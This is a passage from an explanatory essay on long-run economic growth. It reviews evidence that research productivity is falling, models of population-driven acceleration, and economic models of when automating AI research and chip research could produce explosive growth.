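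| What research was meant to improve | Period | Rise in research effort | Change in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFP in the whole US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | Fell 41-fold | 3.4 |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | Fell 18-fold | 0.2 |
| Corn yields, counting seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | Fell 52-fold | 7.2 |
| Wheat yields, counting seed research only | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | Fell 12-fold | 6.8 |
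| Cotton yields, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | Rose by about two-thirds | −0.9 |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | Fell 5-fold | not comparable |
| Years of life saved from heart disease, per clinical trial | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | Fell 25-fold | not comparable |
| Sales of listed firms | three decades | 4-fold | Fell 9-fold | 1.1 |

The figures come from the 2017 version, so β for the whole economy is 3.4, not the more commonly used 3.1. The authors do not calculate β for the two medical rows because those rows count new drugs and years of life instead of percentage growth.

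The result for chips is the most convincing. Bloom and colleagues counted research by 30 chip makers and 11 makers of chip equipment, including largely forgotten firms such as Fairchild. Intel did only 0.4% of the research in 1971, so counting Intel alone would have produced an implausibly large fall in research productivity, of about 350-fold. Other reasonable choices of which research to include give falls of 8-fold to 26-fold.

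The trend in research productivity is less uniform in crops and medicine. If pesticide and herbicide research is included along with seed research, the fall for corn shrinks from 52-fold to 12-fold, and productivity for cotton rises. Cancer research became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s. After that, the gain from each published clinical trial dropped from more than eight years of life per 100,000 people to just over one. Research on new drugs was at its least productive in 2007 and then partly recovered. These reversals suggest that a field can get easier before it gets harder, which a single fixed β cannot describe.

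The evidence from listed firms is broader but weaker. Research productivity fell in more than 85% of them, by about 9% a year on average. But the main sample leaves out any decade in which a firm's sales shrank, and sales are a poor measure of ideas because a firm can grow by taking customers from its rivals. Firms also tend to grow more slowly as they get bigger and older, whether or not ideas are scarce. Relaxing several of the study's rules still leaves large falls, but it cannot remove the effect of ageing.

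For the whole economy, most of the 41-fold fall comes from the denominator, since research increased by a factor of 23 while TFP growth declined by less than a factor of two. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* infers that they are, because research rose and growth did not. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* compares this to seeing a vehicle burn more and more fuel while gaining speed at a constant rate, and concluding that acceleration gets harder at higher speeds. That could be true, but a dragging brake would produce the same readings. Fort and colleagues similarly object that the model can always fit the data if each period and industry may have its own β.

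This objection largely doesn't apply to chips, because the transistors on a chip can be counted without waiting for farmers or managers to adopt a new idea. However, chips also have the lowest positive β in the table, at 0.2. The β for the whole economy is much higher and matters most for growth forecasts, but it is also the most open to other explanations.

### Harder ideas without stagnation

Even a β as high as 3 does not by itself imply stagnation, because rising research effort can offset it. Growth sped up for most of history. If only the difficulty of finding ideas mattered, growth would have been fastest in prehistory and slowed ever since. Ideas may have been getting harder to find all along, but the population grew and people built better tools for finding them. A slowdown therefore requires a further change, such as in the growth of research effort, the quality of the tools, or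 the speed at which ideas get harder to find.

Research effort kept growing through the 1970s, so a constant β cannot explain the abrupt drop in American productivity growth early in that decade. But β may not be constant. One of Jones's slides shows several futures that fit the same past, including one where research gets more productive, one where progress comes in waves as new general-purpose technologies arrive, and one where people run out of ideas.

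### Lasting and temporary sources of growth

The semi-endogenous model predicts much slower growth in the future than in the past, because research effort cannot keep growing faster than the population. A country can put a larger share of its workers into research, but the share cannot exceed 100%. Once that share levels off, the number of human researchers can grow only as fast as the population.

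Jones uses the model to divide up the 2% a year by which American output per person has grown since the 1950s.

| Source of growth | Contribution, in percentage points a year | Why it will or won't last |
|---|---|---|
| A larger share of workers doing research | 0.7 | The share has a maximum |
| More education per person | 0.5 | People cannot spend their whole lives in school |
| Better use of people and resources | 0.3 | The gains end when nobody is in the wrong job |
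| A larger share of the population in work | 0.2 | The share has a maximum |
| A growing population, and so more researchers | 0.3 | Lasts as long as the population grows |

Much of the better use of people's talents came from removing barriers. Sandra Day O'Connor, later a Supreme Court justice, graduated third in her class at Stanford Law School in 1952, and the only job a private firm offered her was as a legal secretary. White men held 94% of jobs as doctors, lawyers and managers in 1960, and 60% in 2010. Removing these barriers raised output a great deal, but a country can do it only once. Jones's argument therefore resembles Gordon's, though it concerns the supply of talent and effort rather than the inventions themselves.

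Only the growth in the last row can continue indefinitely, so Jones puts the long-run growth rate at about 0.3% a year instead of 2%. That figure depends on the assumption that output per person eventually rises by a third of a percent for each 1% increase in researchers, which corresponds to a β of about 3. It is not a forecast for the next few decades, because researchers are still a small minority of workers and their share could rise for a long time. Schooling has less room to rise, since Americans already average about 14 years of it.

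Growth in research employment has started to slow in rich countries. In the United States, research employment grew by 3.4% a year from 1981 to 2003 and by 2.1% from 2003 to 2018. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, growth fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. Worldwide growth in research employment barely slowed, from 3.2% a year between 1991 and 2003 to 3.0% afterwards, because other countries were adding researchers quickly. Because ideas cross borders, the world figure probably matters more for frontier growth. With β = 3.1, a 3% annual increase in research employment would support technology growth of just under 1% a year.

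A shrinking population would be worse. If the number of researchers falls by a constant η (eta) a year, technology does not grow slowly forever. It approaches a ceiling:

final level ÷ present level = (1 + βg/η)^(1/β),

where g is the present growth rate of technology. With β = 3.1, g = 1% and researchers declining by 0.5% a year, technology would end up 89% more advanced than it is today and then stay there. Under Romer's assumption that β is zero, the ceiling would be more than seven times the present level, but it would still exist. So with fewer and fewer human researchers, progress could end even if ideas never got any harder to find. Jones calls this outcome an "Empty Planet", because living standards stagnate while the population dwindles. Women in high-income countries now have about 1.7 children on average, too few to keep the population from eventually shrinking without immigration.

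*The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2021) names two forces that could raise growth instead. One is talent the world has so far wasted. China and India each have about as many people as the United States, Europe and Japan combined, and women were only 12% of inventors in 2016, up from 3% in 1976. Jones calculates in the slides that tripling research worldwide would eventually raise incomes by 40%, and increasing it sevenfold would raise them by 90%. He thinks this could easily add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points a year to growth for a century. That would be valuable, but it is only a fraction of what the temporary sources have been contributing, and far short of explosive growth.

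The other force is AI that helps or replaces researchers. The model's pessimistic conclusion depends on n, the growth of research effort, being tied to population growth. If machines could do research, that would no longer hold, because factories can build machines faster than parents can raise and educate children.

### More patents per dollar, but less growth

Fort and colleagues asked separately whether research still produces ideas and whether ideas still produce growth. They matched patents to Census Bureau records of American private firms from 1977 to 2021, which let them include small and unlisted firms that earlier researchers had mostly missed.

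By the 2010s, firms were getting about 1.5 times as many patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research as in the late 1970s. The ratio fell among listed firms, which explains why earlier economists, who often relied on data from those firms, found a decline. Manufacturers' share of patents dropped from over 70% to 30%, while firms in fields such as information and professional services produced many more, so a sample of listed firms, weighted towards big manufacturers, became less representative.

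Fort and colleagues also follow individual firms over time. In the late 1970s, a firm that doubled its research spending could expect about 20% more patents. By 2012–16 it could expect about 39% more. This correlation may not be causal, because a firm with a promising project may both spend more and patent more. But that bias could explain the increase only if it grew over time, which would be odd if promising projects were becoming scarce.

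One of their tests does support Bloom and colleagues. It estimates how many patents the average firm obtained in each period after allowing for the firm's research, using 18 combinations of data and measures. Only two show a clear long-term decline, but one of them is the most direct comparison, between ordinary patents and ordinary research spending. This decline may be partly statistical, because when patents respond more strongly to spending, the part that spending does not explain tends to shrink.

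The link between ideas and growth also held up. In 1977–82, a firm whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster than another's had sales per worker that grew 1.2 points faster. By 2012–17 the difference was 3.7 points. The decline was in the growth that patents do not explain, which rose until the early 1990s and has since fallen to about its 1977–82 level. Part of the early-1990s peak arose because financial firms entered the sales data in 1992. The figures for 2007–12 also include the financial crisis, though growth unrelated to patents or hiring remained slightly negative over the next five years.

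The results conflict less with those of Bloom and colleagues than the titles suggest. Patents account for only 1 to 4 percentage points of sales growth among patenting firms in each five-year period. These contributions total 8 points for 1977–97 and 11 points for 1997–2017, while research spending almost tripled over the whole period. Growth from ideas therefore rose much less than research did. Research productivity, as Bloom and colleagues define it, fell in these data too, even though patents per dollar rose.

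Fort and colleagues suggest several reasons for the puzzle. Percentage growth in a firm's patents almost has to slow as it accumulates more, because a firm with one patent doubles its stock by getting a second, but a firm with 1,000 needs another 1,000. The data also leave out sales by the foreign branches of American firms. The country's total stock of patents has been growing faster over time, which counts against the view that ideas are running out, but it is unclear whether patents are good evidence about ideas.

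### Whether patents measure ideas

Patents have become easier to obtain and more valuable, so firms may now patent things they would once have ignored or kept secret. That would raise the number of patents per research dollar even if research had become less productive. Many useful ideas are also never patented, and Fort and colleagues accept that these might be getting harder to find even if patentable ones are not.

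They answer the worry about patent quality by pointing out that worthless patents should have weakened the link between patents and growth, but the link grew stronger. This is a good reply, but it shows only that patents are still valuable to the firms that own them. A patent can help one firm take sales from another without making the economy more productive.

They also count breakthrough patents, meaning those worded unlike earlier patents but like later ones. Breakthroughs per dollar surged with the personal computer and the internet, then fell steeply, but ended the period higher than they started. This measure shows no steady decline, but it fluctuates too much to show that research is reliably getting easier. The pattern looks more like a series of new fields, each offering many breakthroughs at first and fewer as people work through it. This is close to the waves in Jones's sketch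 and to Gordon's view of the internet.

According to an essay in Asterisk, an earlier version of the study also found that the stock market values the average patent less than it used to. The essay treats this as evidence that markets no longer reward good technology properly, but the decline could equally mean that the average patent now protects a less important idea.

Bloom and colleagues measure real outcomes in their case studies, such as crop yields and deaths, so they do not need patent data. But outcomes also depend on what happens after the discovery. The Asterisk essay gives a hypothetical example in which researchers keep breeding better seeds but farmers don't buy them. Yields would stagnate and research productivity would appear to fall, even though the ideas were as good as ever. Outcome measures therefore miss good ideas that nobody uses, while patent counts don't distinguish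 good ideas from bad ones, so neither method can settle the dispute alone.

### If the obstacle comes after the idea

Some evidence suggests that American firms have become worse at using ideas. A new method raises productivity most when the firms that have it expand and others copy it. According to the Asterisk essay, Ryan Decker and colleagues found that the average firm's productivity was growing as fast as before, but that less productive firms had gained market share from more productive ones. Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates attributed most of a related decline in competition and new firms to laggards no longer catching up with the leaders. The cause is less clear. Leading firms may be using patents or political connections to keep rivals out, or slower workforce growth may have reduced the number of start-ups.

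The cause of the slowdown affects how much AI could help. If ideas are hard to find, a large supply of machine researchers would address the shortage directly, provided their numbers could grow fast enough. If firms already have plenty of ideas but fail to spread them, more researchers of any kind would help less. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* applies this argument to Dario Amodei's vision of AI as a "country of geniuses". The institute, where Fort's co-author Nathan Goldschlag works, notes that the share of inventors in the American workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020 while productivity growth remained weak. It accepts that AI could still raise growth, since AI could also make existing goods and services cheaper.

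The type of obstacle determines how much it would reduce the benefit of extra researchers. If a third of all good ideas go unused, ten times as many ideas would still produce ten times as much growth. If the obstacle subtracts a fixed amount from growth each year, a large enough increase in ideas would outweigh it. Fort and colleagues calculate that the part of patenting firms' growth not explained by patents or hiring was about two percentage points a year lower after 2007 than in the five years before. A loss of that size could account for the whole recent slowdown, but would hardly matter to an economy heading for 30% growth.

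A limit on how quickly firms can adopt new ideas would be far more serious, because growth would stay below it no matter how many researchers there were. For example, hospitals might need years to test each treatment, and factories years to rebuild. Research spending in the Census data grew by only about 3% a year, too slowly to show whether the economy has such a limit.

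## Why growth sped up for most of history

Growth sped up over most of history, even though people presumably made the easiest discoveries first. Davidson notes that annual growth in world output took thousands of years to rise from about 0.03% to 0.3%, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%.

Nearly all early growth was population growth. David Roodman, a colleague of Davidson's at Open Philanthropy, assembled estimates going back beyond 10,000 BCE for *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). Between 10,000 BCE and 1500 CE, population rose about a hundredfold, from 4 million to 425 million, while income per person rose from perhaps $400 a year to $566, in 1990 prices. Explaining why growth sped up therefore mostly means explaining why population growth sped up.

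### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer offered an explanation in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Since people can share inventions, technology improves twice as fast with twice as many people.

His other assumption comes from Thomas Malthus, who thought that any gain in income makes the population grow until income per person falls back to where it was. Better ploughs, for example, feed more children, who grow up to share the same land. Better technology therefore increases the population rather than income per person, and some of the additional people invent things.

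The number of extra people depends on how much land matters. If landowners receive a share s of all income, income per person stays constant when

population growth = technology growth ÷ s.

When s is one-third, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people. The growth rate of technology is proportional to population, so the growth rate of population is too, and population therefore grows hyperbolically.

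This version leaves out the low-hanging-fruit claim. We can include it by setting β to 1, so that research productivity halves each time technology doubles. With s still at a third, population rises eightfold whenever technology doubles. The table starts with a population of 4 million that takes 3,000 years to double.

| Population | Technology | Research productivity | Growth rate | Years to double at that rate |
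|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3,000 |
| 32 million | 2 | 1/2 | 4 | 750 |
| 256 million | 4 | 1/4 | 16 | 188 |
| 2 billion | 8 | 1/8 | 64 | 47 |

Ideas get much harder to find, but the number of people looking for them rises faster. By the last row, each person contributes an eighth as much to growth as at the start, but there are 512 times as many people, so growth is 64 times as fast. Growth would be constant if β were 3, because the two effects would cancel, and would slow down if β were higher. In general, the loop speeds up growth only if β × s is less than 1.

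The common modern estimate of β, 3.1, would narrowly fail this test. But Kremer calls a third a generous figure for land's share, and he also considers 0.1, which raises the limit on β to 10. Roodman also uses 0.1 for natural resources. He recalculates β from American data using research spending instead of the number of researchers, and gets 4.0, far below that limit. Land probably earned more than a tenth of income when nearly everybody farmed, though, so steep diminishing returns could have stopped the loop in early history.

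Kremer checked his prediction against estimates of world population. Between 10,000 BCE and 1960, population rose about 750-fold and its growth rate rose about 450-fold, from 0.0045% to 2.0% a year.

He also found a natural experiment in the rising seas that, around the end of the last ice age, separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from one another. By 1500, the larger regions had more advanced technology. Population density followed roughly the same order, with 4.9 people per square kilometre in the Old World, 0.36 in the Americas and 0.03 in Australia. Tasmanians had lost the ability to make bone tools, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. If technology were unrelated to size, the chance of the five regions falling into this order would be 1 in 120.

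This is good evidence that small, isolated populations progress slowly. It is weaker evidence for the exact loop, because a large region also tends to have more plants and animals worth domesticating. Kremer's equation predicts only 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas, about a sixth of the estimated density.

### How smaller families broke the loop

Kremer's model also explains why the acceleration ended. Population can grow only so fast, however much food there is. Once technology improved too fast for population to keep up, income per person began to rise. Rising income speeds up population growth at first but slows it once incomes are high, partly because parents then lose more pay when they take time away from work and spend more on educating each child.

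Birth rates began to fall in the richer countries around 1880. Worldwide, the average number of children per woman fell from about 5.0 in the early 1950s to 2.5 in the late 2010s. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968.

After this demographic transition, better technology made people richer instead of more numerous, so more ideas no longer led to more inventors. Research effort could still grow, but not at an accelerating rate. In the semi-endogenous model, steady growth in research effort gives only steady growth in technology. Extra output still paid for more machines and laboratories, but Davidson argues that this was not enough to keep growth accelerating, because doubling capital and technology has much less effect when the number of workers stays the same.

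The timing fits well, since growth in the leading economies stopped speeding up within several decades of the fall in births. But the fall in births does not explain why American growth stayed so close to 2% even as the country's population growth dropped from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, which should have slowed growth considerably. Jones attributes the steady growth to the rising share of workers in research. Roodman points out that economists can explain accelerating growth more easily than steady growth, which they usually get by assuming that population or technology grows at a fixed rate.

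If Kremer is right, growth can slow without any sudden shortage of ideas once higher output stops leading to more people, and so to more researchers. Growth could speed up again if output could be turned into more researchers in some other way, for example by spending it on AI that does research.

### Roodman's curve and the year 2047

Roodman fitted the equation growth rate = a × Y^b, where Y is world output, to data from 10,000 BCE to 2019. He added random shocks, so a plague or a lucky invention in one century affects all later ones. His preferred estimate of b is 0.55, which means the growth rate rises by about 46% each time output doubles. Most real observations fall near the middle of his simulated histories. In half of the futures he simulated from 2019, output reaches infinity by 2047, and in practically all of them it does so eventually.

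In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman takes the equation's prediction of infinite output as a sign that it omits something that matters when growth is very fast, such as delays in adopting inventions or limits on energy. When he adds natural resources to a related model and lets production use them up, output rises sharply and then collapses. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that output could explode or collapse. He considers AI the most plausible cause of an explosion. He does not know whether the recent slowdown is permanent or a pause lasting a century or so.

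The year 2047 deserves little weight. The growth rate on a curve like this equals 1 ÷ (b × years left before infinity), which implies that the world economy should have grown by about 6.5% in 2019 and should be growing by about 9% a year now. It is actually growing by about 3%. When Roodman used only data up to 2000, his median date was 2031, so adding the next 19 years of data made the date 16 years later.

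In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to 2,000 years of world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. They were probably joking about the date, but the curve fit the past well. Population growth began to fall within a decade, and when the date arrived last month, a little over eight billion people were alive. The curve failed because people started behaving differently, so more accurate data on ancient populations would not have fixed it.

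Growth may have peaked for good. A comment on *Hyperbolic growth* notes that the world economy has doubled three times since 1965 while its growth rate fell from about 6% to 3.5%, which seems to have no precedent. Earlier slowdowns have reversed, though. In Kremer's figures, population growth fell from about 0.12% a year in the thousand years before 1 CE to 0.04% in the thousand years after, then rose again. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, suggests that the decline of the Roman Empire may have contributed to this slowdown. But world output did not double during that period. If growth depends on the size of the economy, it is natural to measure a slowdown's length in doublings, and the present one is then much longer.

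### Smooth acceleration or a few jumps

Estimates for the years before 1500 are very rough. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, reviewed them in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). As far as he can tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

Estimates of output are less reliable, because researchers multiply these populations by guesses about income. Roodman assumes an income of $400 in 10,000 BCE and fills most of the gaps before 1500 by assuming that income rose along with population. To test whether errors matter, he raised and then lowered the old figures, changing the earliest by a factor of up to 2.7. This moved the median date of the explosion only to 2043 or 2050. But he shifted all the figures in the same direction each time, so the test would miss an error in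 the pattern of growth within ancient times.

Garfinkel accepts that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but finds almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. He thinks a single change at that time fits the data at least as well. Economists have models of such a change. In one that Davidson describes, better technology eventually lets firms switch to methods that need much less land. This causes a one-time rise in growth, because the shortage of land no longer holds it back. If that is what happened, history gives much less reason to expect another acceleration.

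Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, sees several jumps instead of one. In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998), he divides history into hunting, farming and industry. Each mode multiplied world output by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. He takes this as weak evidence that another mode could begin within a century, with output doubling in days. Someone who thinks growth sped up in jumps rather than smoothly may therefore expect an even faster explosion, although two past transitions are a very small sample from which to predict a third.

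The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied to Garfinkel that throwing out the ancient data mostly leaves people with whatever they believed beforehand. A model with three growth rates has more numbers to adjust, so it should fit better even if it is wrong, but he thinks it fits terribly after 1500, when the data are best.

In a reply to the same post, Roodman objects that Garfinkel mostly tests whether the growth rate is exactly proportional to output, although any b above zero leads to an explosion. But he finds it plausible that growth sped up in separate episodes, and he gives significant weight to the possibility that all of them are in the past. His own results give some support to the idea of separate episodes. When he predicted each observation using only earlier data, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in more than 90% of his simulations, and output since 1990 has been unusually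 low compared with the simulations.

Growth clearly rose a great deal between 1500 and the 1960s. With present data, it is nearly impossible to know whether growth was already speeding up in ancient times.

### Gordon's unique episode

Gordon suggests that growth since 1750 could be a unique episode. His view differs from Kremer's partly because he measures output per person. If better technology mostly led to more people before 1750, incomes could have stayed flat for centuries while technology kept improving. Gordon's figures therefore leave out much of the earlier progress.

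However, large and lasting gains in living standards have happened only once, and Roodman's equation describes them badly. When he fits it to income per person alone, the median simulated history explodes by 6600 BCE.

| Reading of the record | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Kremer's loop, now broken | Growth slows with population growth, unless output can again produce more researchers |
| Roodman's curve, taken literally | Growth passes 30% a year around 2040 |
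| Hanson's modes | Growth stays fairly steady until a new mode begins, then becomes far faster |
| A single transition around the Industrial Revolution | Growth continues at roughly its modern rate |
| Gordon's unique episode | Growth fades and does not return to its peak |

Kremer and Gordon both give reasons to expect slower growth from human researchers, so a further slowdown would not show which of them is right. The two causes are hard to separate because birth rates fell and the benefits of the great inventions faded within about a century of each other. Kremer and Gordon differ about what would happen if the number of researchers could again rise with output, which has not been possible in any economy since the demographic transition.

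## When automated research overcomes diminishing returns

Growth can explode even as ideas get harder to find, as long as research effort rises fast enough. With β = 3.1, the usual estimate for the whole economy, technology could grow by 30% a year if research effort rose about 2.3-fold every year. The number of human researchers worldwide has been growing by about 3% a year and cannot grow nearly that fast, but the number of machines doing research might. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the supply of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. That pace depends on investors putting in more money every year, so it can last only if AI starts to earn enough to fund its own expansion or starts to improve its own successors.

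### From one technology to the whole economy

The simplest feedback loop is a technology that helps people improve it, as computers help engineers design better computers. If the number of human researchers is fixed,

growth of technology = constant × (technology level)^(−β).

Growth then speeds up only if β is below zero, so that each advance makes the next one easier. β is a net figure that already includes the help researchers get from better tools. Of the fields for which Bloom and colleagues calculated β, only cotton had a negative value.

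AI software differs from earlier tools because it could supply the researchers as well as help them. Suppose that AI does all the research on its own software, and that the stock of chips is fixed. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort is then proportional to the technology level, and if λ is 1,

growth of technology = constant × (technology level)^(1 − β).

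Growth now speeds up whenever β is below 1. With β = 0.8, each doubling of efficiency lowers research productivity by 43% but doubles the number of researchers, so growth rises by 15%. With β = 1.25, research productivity falls by 58% and growth falls by 16%. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but in the second they get harder faster than the number of researchers grows. If λ is not 1, growth speeds up when λ/β is greater than 1. Economists call this ratio the return to research, which is the number of times technology doubles when the total research done so far doubles.

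Two technologies can produce explosive growth together even if neither could alone. AI labour, the amount of work that AI systems can do, depends on both software and chips. Suppose that β is 1.5 for each, and that machines do all the research. If AI labour grows by 3% a year, software improves by 3 ÷ 1.5 = 2% a year, and so do chips. Together they make AI labour grow by 4%, up from 3%, so growth speeds up. If only software improved, AI labour growth would fall from 3% to 2% and keep falling.

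The remaining link is money. Higher output once led to more inventors, and it could now buy more chips:

AI labour = software efficiency × hardware efficiency × spending on chips.

If firms spend a constant share of output on chips, the last factor grows as fast as output does.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine these loops in one model. It has four kinds of work: producing goods and services (Y), improving software (S), improving hardware (H), and all other research (A). In each, machines do a share f of the tasks and a fixed number of people do the rest. Growth explodes if

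f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1 − α)β_A) > 1,

where α is again capital's share of income, roughly a third.

To see where this comes from, suppose that AI labour rises by 1%. Software research then rises by f_S%, which eventually makes software f_S/β_S% more efficient. The same reasoning gives f_H/β_H% for hardware. In production, the extra AI labour raises output by f_Y%, and spending on chips rises by the same percentage. General research eventually improves technology throughout the economy by f_A/β_A%. This raises output by more than f_A/β_A%, because people invest part of the gain in buildings and equipment, which raise output again. The last term divides by 1 − α to account for this investment. If α is a third, for example, a 1% improvement in technology eventually raises output by 1.5%.

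The four terms add up to the percentage by which AI labour rises again as a result of the initial 1% increase. If the total is more than 1, each increase is bigger than the last, and if it is less than 1, the increases shrink towards zero.

### How much automation is enough

With β at about 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for general research, the terms are very unequal.

| Kind of work | Term in the condition | Value if machines do all of it |
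|---|---|---|
| Producing goods and services | f_Y | 1 |
| Software research | f_S/β_S | 1 |
| Hardware research | f_H/β_H | 5 |
| General research | f_A/((1 − α)β_A) | about 0.5 |

The values add up to about 7.5, so if machines did the same share of every kind of work, the threshold would be 1 ÷ 7.5, or 13%. If they did only software and hardware research, they would need to do 1 ÷ 6, or 17%, of each, and if they did only hardware research, 1 ÷ 5, or 20%. General research, where ideas are hardest to find, barely affects these figures. An economy can therefore have a β of 3.1 overall and still meet the condition easily, because the research that produces more AI labour has a much lower β.

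If the total is only slightly above 1, growth speeds up very slowly, so passing a threshold does not imply rapid acceleration. In the hyperbolic equation, with growth starting at 3% and an exponent b of only 0.01, output would take more than 3,000 years to reach infinity. Evidence that machines did 14% of all work would therefore not show that growth was about to reach 30%.

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simulation to see how quickly an explosion could happen. They assumed that AI does all software research and 5% of the work everywhere else, and based the model's other numbers on recent trends in AI. Within six years, the simulated economy reached a singularity, where the equations give infinite values.

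In the condition for explosive growth, software contributes 1, hardware 0.25, production 0.05 and general research about 0.02, for a total of 1.32. Software alone would be exactly at the threshold of 1, and most of the rest comes from automating a twentieth of hardware research. Growth would still explode with a more pessimistic β of 1.2 instead of 1 for software, which gives a total of 1.15, or of 1 instead of 0.2 for hardware, which gives 1.12. With both, the total would be 0.95 and growth would not explode.

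The simulation is less convincing as a forecast of output. Output becomes infinite even though people still do 95% of the work of producing goods and services. This can happen only if abundant AI labour on some tasks can make up for scarce human labour on others. If the tasks are weak links, output stays limited unless automation keeps spreading. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities could improve much faster while output growth hardly changed.

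### How firm the figure for hardware is

β for hardware affects the condition most, because hardware contributes two-thirds of the total. Its value of 0.2 comes from Bloom and colleagues' study of computer chips, which found that research effort rose by about 7% a year while transistors per chip rose by about 35% (7 ÷ 35 = 0.2). Their other measures of research effort give values between about 0.14 and 0.22.

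AI labour, however, depends on how much computing a dollar buys, which need not rise as fast as the number of transistors on a chip. If it rose half as fast, β would be 0.4. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) also point out that such studies measure research effort by total spending, which includes equipment as well as people. Machines that replaced the people but not the equipment would achieve less than a β of 0.2 implies.

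The low thresholds are another reason for caution. Engineers have used software to design chips for decades, yet companies had to keep adding researchers to maintain the same pace of progress. If computers had been doing a fifth of the research and β really were 0.2, progress should have become self-sustaining long ago. The estimate of β is probably too low because spending understates how much work the computers did. Suppose they did a fifth of the research and their power rose by 35% a year. Effective research effort would then have grown by about 12% a year instead of 7%, and β would be 0.35. The threshold for hardware research alone would rise from 20% to 35%.

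A β measured over 43 years also might not hold for the next 43. Transistors cannot be smaller than atoms, and further shrinking gets much harder as chip makers approach that limit. The table below gives the share of work machines would have to do for growth to explode at different values of β for hardware.

| β for hardware | All four kinds of work | Software and hardware research only | Hardware research only |
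|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% | 17% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 29% | 40% |
| 1 | 29% | 50% | 100% (borderline) |
| 3.1 | 36% | 76% | impossible |
| Chips stop improving | 40% | 100% (borderline) | impossible |

A higher β for hardware makes an explosion driven by research alone much less likely, but it has less effect if machines also do a lot of the work in the rest of the economy. If chips stopped improving, the threshold for automation across the whole economy would still be only 40%, because people could keep building more chips of the same quality.

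### Estimates for AI software

For software, economists usually report the return to research, λ/β, instead of β. This return must exceed 1 for AI software to explode on its own. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) collects the published estimates and adds a new one. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho studied chess programs, and Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden studied computer vision. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated returns for several areas of AI, including computer vision and language models.

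| Estimate | Area | Return to research | Range | β if λ is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.2 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.8 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.8 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.5 |
| Tadepalli | Running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.9 |

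Most of the central estimates of β are above 1, but every range includes values below 1 except the one for language models, the most relevant area. A β of about 1 is a reasonable summary, but near that value, a small error in the estimate can change whether software progress is predicted to speed up or fade.

Chan and colleagues calculate how fast software would improve if Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of the return, which run from 1.2 to 1.9, held after AI had taken over all AI research. Software efficiency now doubles about every 4.5 months. Each later doubling would take 76% as long as the one before, and progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half. They use the average values λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. A λ of 1.40 is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers would multiply progress by 2.6, when the usual assumption is that researchers partly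 duplicate each other's work. If λ were 1, the tenfold speed-up would take about two years if the return stayed the same, but there would be no speed-up if β stayed at 1.01.

The estimates could be wrong in either direction. Researchers were improving the algorithms while AI companies used far more computing power every year, and some of the improvements work well only at large scale, so the return would be lower if the supply of chips were fixed. But most estimates leave out improvements that companies make after the main stage of training. Ho and Whitfill also measure research effort by the number of people who publish papers in a field, which misses useful work in neighbouring fields. Economists have tested these equations only on growth of a few per cent a year.

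The standard model also assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, since no number of first-year students would do better AI research than a leading scientist. His model therefore separates efficiency, which determines how much work AI can do, from capability, which determines what share of research tasks it can do at all. Both must improve fast enough, because AI that only becomes more efficient is soon limited by the tasks that only people can do, while AI that only becomes more capable has to spread a fixed amount of computing over more and more tasks.

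Tadepalli estimates that capability is improving easily fast enough to overcome diminishing returns, with a return of 3.45, and that efficiency is on the borderline, at 1.07. When he varies the inputs within their plausible ranges, software progress becomes explosive in 49% of the simulations, though he warns against reading this as a probability. The most uncertain input by far is how quickly efficiency is improving, as published estimates differ by a factor of ten. AI companies could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing figures they already have.

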